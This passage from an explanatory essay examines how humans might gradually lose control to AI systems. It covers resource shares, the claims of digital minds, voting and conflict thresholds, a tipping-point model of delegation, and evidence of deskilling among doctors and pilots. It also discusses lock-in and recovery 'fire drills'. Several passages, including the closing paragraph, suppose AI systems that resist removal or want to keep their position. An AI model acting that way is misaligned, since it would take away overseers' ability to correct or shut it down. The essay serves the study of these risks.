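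Forethought also argues that views on which value levels off are less reassuring about a small share than they seem. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including whatever exists beyond human reach, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny stretch of the value curve. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the value of a share would again be nearly proportional to its size. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, but good and bad things count separately, a future could lose half its potential value when as little as one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad ends. People with 5% of the resources would then have to worry mainly about how the other 95% was used.

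A large share doesn't guarantee a good result either. Forethought expects the best uses of resources to be far more valuable than typical ones, so people who kept every galaxy could still waste nearly all of the galaxies' potential, and people who used a small share wisely might achieve more.

### What AI systems might be owed

The last two points suggest that the value of the future depends on both sides' use of resources. If each unit of resources produces value *h* when humans direct it and *a* when AI systems do, and humans have a share *s*, the value per unit of the total is

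*V* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*a*

If *h* is 1 and *s* is 5%, *V* is 0.05 when AI systems produce nothing of value (*a* = 0). If they do 80% as well as people, *V* is 0.81, and most of the apparent loss disappears. If they do 50% better than people, *V* is about 1.48, and leaving everything to humans would be a mistake from an impartial point of view. Kulveit and colleagues' extreme case, in which an economy runs calculations irrelevant to humans, amounts to assuming that *a* is close to zero, while Barnett's moral argument assumes that it isn't.

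Shulman and Bostrom think *a* could be very high. They consider digital minds, AI systems with experiences or desires of their own, which might turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Such minds might also think faster, avoid disease and feel more intense pleasure.

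A strict utilitarian who wanted to maximise total well-being would then have to give digital minds everything, even if humanity died out. Shulman and Bostrom note that more ordinary principles also cause problems. Suppose a government divides $100 trillion a year equally among 8 billion people, who get $12,500 each. If 800 billion digital minds also qualify for an equal share, everyone gets about $124 a year, which might be plenty for a digital mind but is too little to feed a person.

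Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, this is almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Because digital minds could make the world much richer, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the compromise may also be at least 90% as desirable, from an ordinary human perspective, as humans keeping everything. This estimate assumes that extra resources matter less to people once they have a lot. The compromise would satisfy someone who wants a good life, but not someone who wants as many galaxies as possible. It would also leave people almost defenceless if the digital minds broke the agreement.

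Shulman and Bostrom recognise that such a bargain would be hard to keep. Societies could limit how quickly digital minds reproduce, or make anyone who copies themselves share their vote with the copies. They argue that similar rules would seem fair if humans could have a baby every few minutes. They also suggest designing digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges, but worry that engineering someone's consent in advance may be wrong.

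*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that is better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being, yet one of their reasons for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be numerous. A million ordinary minds differ from one mind with a million times the capacity for happiness. Someone who thinks numbers shouldn't override a person's basic needs could reject the million minds' claim to that person's food and still be unsure about the single mind's claim.

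### Individuals and the species

The aristocrats in Barnett's example gained as individuals while their class lost, but most members of a group can also lose while the group keeps its full share. If people direct 5% of a hundredfold economy and divide it equally, each has five times as much as the average person had before. If people direct all of it but 1% of them own 99.9%, each of the others has about a tenth of the old average. Almost everyone is better off in the first case, though humanity's share is smaller. Trammell and Patel fear an outcome like the second, in which the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies. Such an outcome would also score badly on Heitzig and Potham's measure of total human power, in which one person's gain can't always make up for another's loss.

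Living people and the species can also have different interests over time. Someone alive today might reasonably care about the next eighty years and their grandchildren's lives, and fivefold incomes would serve those interests well. Losing a billion galaxies would mostly affect people who don't exist yet. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up one view of such people as "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, nobody has a duty to bring them into existence, so missing out on them is not a loss. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would also give people no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. They expect more people to accept a milder version, which gives extra weight to those who already exist without ignoring everyone else.

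Even without that view, successive generations could give up nearly all of their share of the economy through choices that each benefit the generation making them. Suppose the economy quadruples every generation, and each generation trades half of its remaining share to AI systems for an easier life. Each generation would still own twice as much as its parents did. After seven generations, people would be 128 times as rich as they were at the start but would direct less than 1% of the economy.

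## Thresholds and the point of no return

At some point in those seven generations, people might lose the ability to change course. Their share halves in each generation, so we can't identify that point from the share alone. Any threshold would depend on something else, such as a voting rule, the technology of war, the price of food, or how many people still know how to do the work they have handed over.

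### Five candidate thresholds

The table lists five things whose loss might matter more than an ordinary fall in share.

| What people lose | What its level depends on | Human share at which they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| A majority | The voting rule | 50% of votes if a simple majority decides |
| A veto | The voting rule, or a legal right to refuse | One-third of votes if changes need two-thirds |
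| The ability to win a conflict | How much an advantage in strength matters | Perhaps 10% to 37% of strength |
| The means of subsistence | What people need, as a fraction of the total | 10% of a $100 trillion economy if they need $10 trillion |
| The ability to take tasks back | Skills, costs, and whether AI systems cooperate | No fixed level |

The first two thresholds exist only where people vote. People who lose a majority can lose most of their voting power at once, as in the council of humans and AI systems. But if their share of consumer spending falls from 51% to 49%, shops just stock slightly fewer things for them. People can also keep a veto after losing their majority. If constitutional changes need two-thirds of the votes, people could fall from 66% to 34% and still block any change, provided they voted together.

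In a conflict, the threshold share depends on technology. Suppose people think resistance is hopeless once their chance of winning falls to 10%. By the contest formula, this happens when they hold 10% of total strength if *m* is 1, 25% if *m* is 2 and 37% if *m* is 4. New weapons that raise *m* could therefore push people past the threshold without changing their share. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss within a single country, where revolt has always been the population's last resort. A state whose AI systems could predict unrest and shut it down early would remove that option, even if citizens were as numerous and as angry as before.

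People need a fixed amount to subsist, so the share of the economy they need shrinks as the economy grows. If 8 billion people need $1,250 each a year, they need 10% of a $100 trillion economy but only 0.1% of one a hundred times larger. Growth lowers the share of farmland they need much less.

Nobody can work out the fifth threshold from a rule or a price. People with a 90% share might be unable to take tasks back if the other 10% includes the electricity grid and no human knows how to run it, while people with a 20% share might manage easily if they could resume most of the delegated work within a week. Whether people can take tasks back also affects how much the other four thresholds matter, since losing a majority for a year is much less serious than losing it for good.

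### How permanent a loss is

Two countries where people make 30% of public decisions both have a share *s* of 0.3, but only one may be able to raise it easily. In the first, officials still handle a sample of every kind of case, several suppliers compete to provide the software, and parliament can cancel any system at a month's notice. In the second, the officials who knew the work have retired, and one system runs everything, including the payroll for anyone who might replace it.

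The failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much effective agency people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful agency after a given hazardous process, such as decades of delegation. According to the analysis, a low value of either quantity does not prove that the loss of agency is permanent, and neither does a failure to recover by some date. Someone who claims permanence would also have to explain why every realistic means of recovery will remain unavailable. The analysis does not estimate either quantity.

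Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draw a similar distinction for loss of control over AI. They rate scenarios by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They also found that existing definitions disagree about whether control can be regained. The International AI Safety Report's definition implies that people have no clear path to regaining it, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible.

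However, they used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. A comfortable but permanent loss of control might cost very little money, so their method would probably underrate the case that matters most here.

A society can also be unable to recover for several reasons. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They think control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned. A town could own its waterworks and still lose control of them if nobody has authority to choose a new target, the sensors are wrong, the pumps are too weak for a flood, or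 the contractors have other aims.

In all four cases the town keeps its legal title. Like shareholders in AI-run companies, it can lose practical control long before it loses ownership. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how formal authority might persist after effective influence has disappeared. A share measured by legal title could therefore stay at 100% well after the last realistic chance to reverse course has passed. Title would still be useful if somebody else could run the pumps, because a court might then use it to order a contractor out.

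### A tipping model

A simple equation shows how two societies with the same share could move in opposite directions. It is an illustration, not a description of any real society:

d*s*/d*t* = *r* *s*(1 − *s*)(*s* − *c*)

Here *r* sets the speed of change, and *c* is a tipping point between 0 and 1. The human share *s* rises towards 1 when it is above *c* and falls towards 0 when it is below *c*. This could happen if people who still direct a lot can use their votes, money and skills to win back more, while people who direct little lose practice and bargaining power.

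The table follows two societies that both start with a human share of 0.30, with *r* at 0.2 per year.

| Year | Human share if *c* = 0.2 | Human share if *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

In the first year, human control rises by about 0.4 percentage points in one society and falls by about the same amount in the other. A survey could easily miss this difference, although the first society is heading for almost complete human control and the second for almost none.

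The gap between *s* and *c* is a margin of safety. If *c* is 0.40, a society with *s* at 0.45 would recover from a shock that lowered *s* by 4 percentage points, but not from one that lowered it by 6. Stix and colleagues describe a comparable "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick takeover with an accumulative loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers the loss.

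The tipping point can also move. If *c* rose from 0.2 to 0.4 while people's share of control stayed at 0.30, they would pass the point of no return.

The equation has a tipping point built in, but people disagree about whether one exists. If the share instead moved a tenth of the remaining way toward some long-run level each year, there would be no tipping point. Under the equation, every society above *c* also returns to complete human control, although people might be happy to leave half their tasks to AI systems permanently. A more careful version would define *c* as the lowest share from which people could recover if they wanted to.

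To estimate *c*, researchers would have to observe how institutions with different human shares changed after a disturbance. Suppose 50 hospitals lose their AI systems for a month and then get them back. Over the next few years, the human share of diagnoses rises in hospitals where it was above 35% and keeps falling in the others. That would suggest a tipping point of around 35% for hospitals. The tipping point might be quite different for banks, and there would be even less reason to apply the hospital estimate to armies.

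### How delegation could create a tipping point

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, derive a tipping point from assumptions about how people learn. Their model follows a person's skill, θ, and the fraction of tasks the person delegates to AI, *p*. Both range from 0 to 1:

dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

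In the first equation, doing tasks oneself builds skill, and delegating them lets it decay (Δ measures how strongly). In the second, people delegate more if the AI (with skill θₐ) does better work than they do, and κ measures how fast they adjust.

If people never changed how much they delegated, their skill would settle at a single level. With Δ at 2, someone who always delegated half their tasks would end up with a skill of one-third, whatever their initial skill, and could recover by delegating less. When people adjust how much they delegate in response to the AI's performance, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each.

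Better AI can lower this boundary. Take a person with a skill of 0.5 and an AI that is equally good. With Δ at 2, the person reaches the boundary when they delegate a third of their tasks, so delegating 20% is safe. If the AI's skill then rises to 0.8, the boundary drops to 11% or lower, and delegating 20% is no longer safe. The person may not notice for a long time, since their work can improve at first while their own skill declines.

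Huang and Vishnoi found the same two outcomes in several variants of the model. In one, people also learn from the AI's answers, which leaves them with some skill even in the worse outcome. But a society, unlike an individual, can turn to somebody else who kept the skill. Most people in a society of specialists could forget how to navigate by the stars, and the society could still have enough navigators. The model therefore fits a whole society only if almost everyone delegates the same tasks.

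The existence of a tipping point can at least be tested. Researchers would record how much each person delegates and regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The tasks must be random because someone who kept only the easy ones would look more skilled than they were. Huang and Vishnoi work through an invented example with an AI skill of 0.8. As a learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% over four periods, their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The fitted boundary is below 10% delegation, so this learner was above it from the start. If there is a tipping point, real data should show people above the boundary continuing to lose skill and people below it gaining skill. If both groups drifted towards the same level, that would be evidence against a tipping point.

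### Evidence that skills decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to spot polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction, 1,443 in total, by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about 60 fewer per 1,000 colonoscopies (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 105).

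The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use the software, so the decline could also reflect the season or a change in which patients had colonoscopies without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which presents a Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce. It also notes that randomised trials found the software raises detection while doctors are using it, though more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this. A hospital might therefore find more adenomas overall but become less able to find them without the software.

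Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, collect results from other fields. After four 90-minute sessions with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4, students scored 17% lower than a control group in exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss, which suggests that the loss came from skipping the practice. Among airline pilots who had relied on autopilot for years, 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness, although their physical flying skills remained good. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% fall in average skill, which is a rough approximation because a pilot who narrowly fails a test hasn't lost everything the test measures.

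Park and colleagues built a tipping-point model in which human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. They estimate that GPT-4 had reached 86% in March 2023. Taken literally, the threshold implies that a collapse should already be under way. However, they say that current evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay but not the existence of the threshold.

None of these figures measures how quickly the skills would return with practice. The Polish doctors might have regained them within a few weeks of working without the software, in which case the loss would be real but easy to reverse.

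### Taking decisions back

England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers proposed. After an outcry in August, the government went back to the teachers' grades within days. None of the three obstacles that Boudreaux named in the RAND interview (unwilling AI systems, lost skills and the cost of removal) hindered this reversal. The algorithm could not resist, and teachers had already submitted the grades that replaced its results.

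People can also take back part of a job. Park and colleagues point out that American aviation regulators have recommended that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. This way, airlines can keep autopilots without letting pilots forget how to fly.

Returning work from AI to people is much harder when people no longer have the skills to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will soon do the work, so a skill could start to disappear before AI can replace it. If a hospital system stops training a kind of specialist and training takes ten years, returning the work to people would take at least ten years and require someone who could still teach it.

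Competition is another obstacle, because companies that are able to take their decisions back from AI might not risk doing so alone. Suppose ten delivery firms let AI systems set their routes and prices, which cuts their costs by 15%. Any one of them could rehire its planners, but it would have to charge more than the other nine. A law that applied to all ten could solve the problem. The industry's ability to reverse delegation would then depend on the human share of control in politics, as well as on its own staff.

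These cases are good evidence about skills and costs, but they provide almost no evidence about AI systems that would resist removal, because none of the software involved tried to stay in use.

### When the point of no return might come

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This might be the day an unaligned AI builds swarms of tiny robots, but Kokotajlo thinks it would probably come much earlier. It could be when developers deploy the AI, when they finish training it, or even years before that, if less advanced systems have already caused things to go wrong. Kokotajlo also expects people to lose influence over the future gradually rather than in a single day.

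If that is right, the point of no return could come while people still direct nearly everything. An AI that had just finished training might not yet control any money or votes, so *s* could be close to 1. Kokotajlo also argues that the point is reasonably likely to come before the world economy grows noticeably faster, but cautions that the arguments are not conclusive. Labour shares and growth rates would then be poor warning signs, because they might change only after it was too late to act. However, Kokotajlo defines the point by people's ability to reduce risk, and even if they lost most of that ability, the AI might happen to behave well.

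A loss of control could last much longer if the usual causes of political change disappeared. Past regimes have often ended when leaders died, successors wanted something different, or soldiers stopped obeying. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove many of these causes. Computers can store a detailed statement of an institution's goals and correct copying errors, and AI systems that enforce those goals would not have to age or change their aims. If the institution could also defend itself against outside threats, it might last for millions or even trillions of years.

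The argument is about what would be technically possible and does not imply that AI systems would be in charge. People could use the same technology to lock in a constitution that guaranteed them control. That would protect the human share of control, but later generations might be unable to correct a mistake in the constitution. They would then have lost the ability to change goals, which Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control.

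### Whether anyone could find the threshold in time

Sceptics can reasonably doubt that anyone could identify a threshold in advance. People can locate a tipping point most reliably after crossing it, and no earlier society has crossed one with AI. An estimate would also go out of date whenever a better model moved the boundary. There may not be an exact threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses an S-shaped curve to illustrate how control could deteriorate steeply without a sudden break. On that curve, risk might climb from 12% to 88% as several pressures build, and no single step would look decisive. Boudreaux likewise warns that people might lose their agency without any clear, dramatic moment.

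One reply is that people don't need to know where the threshold is to test whether they could take a task back. Park and colleagues recommend "fire drills", in which people regularly work without AI, and compare them to military training with degraded equipment. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to pay 10,000 claims a day, of which 2,000 are urgent. Once a year it switches the AI off for a day. Staff pay 6,000 claims in the first drill, 4,500 in the second and 3,200 in the third. If the trend continues, within two years they won't be able to pay even the urgent claims. The office can see this without estimating *c*, while it still has time to train people.

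Repeated drills might also show that a tipping point is getting closer. In the tipping equation, a society that has lost a little control recovers at a rate of *r*(1 − *c*). With *r* at 0.2, it recovers half of a small loss in about 4 years if *c* is 0.2 and 17 years if *c* is 0.8. Park and colleagues suggest watching for this kind of slowdown, which often comes before sudden changes in other complex systems. The slowdown can also have ordinary causes, such as a smaller training budget.

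Drills give people practice as well as information, though perhaps not enough practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations, with AI at 90% of expert performance, working without it one day in five raised long-run human skill from 0.16 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is full skill. Working without it two days in five raised skill to 0.53.

A successful drill can also be misleading. An office that copes without AI for a day might not cope for six months, and it might be relying on banks and phone networks whose AI systems are still running. A drill is a poor test of whether an AI would give up control, because an AI that wanted to keep its position would have little reason to resist being switched off for a day.
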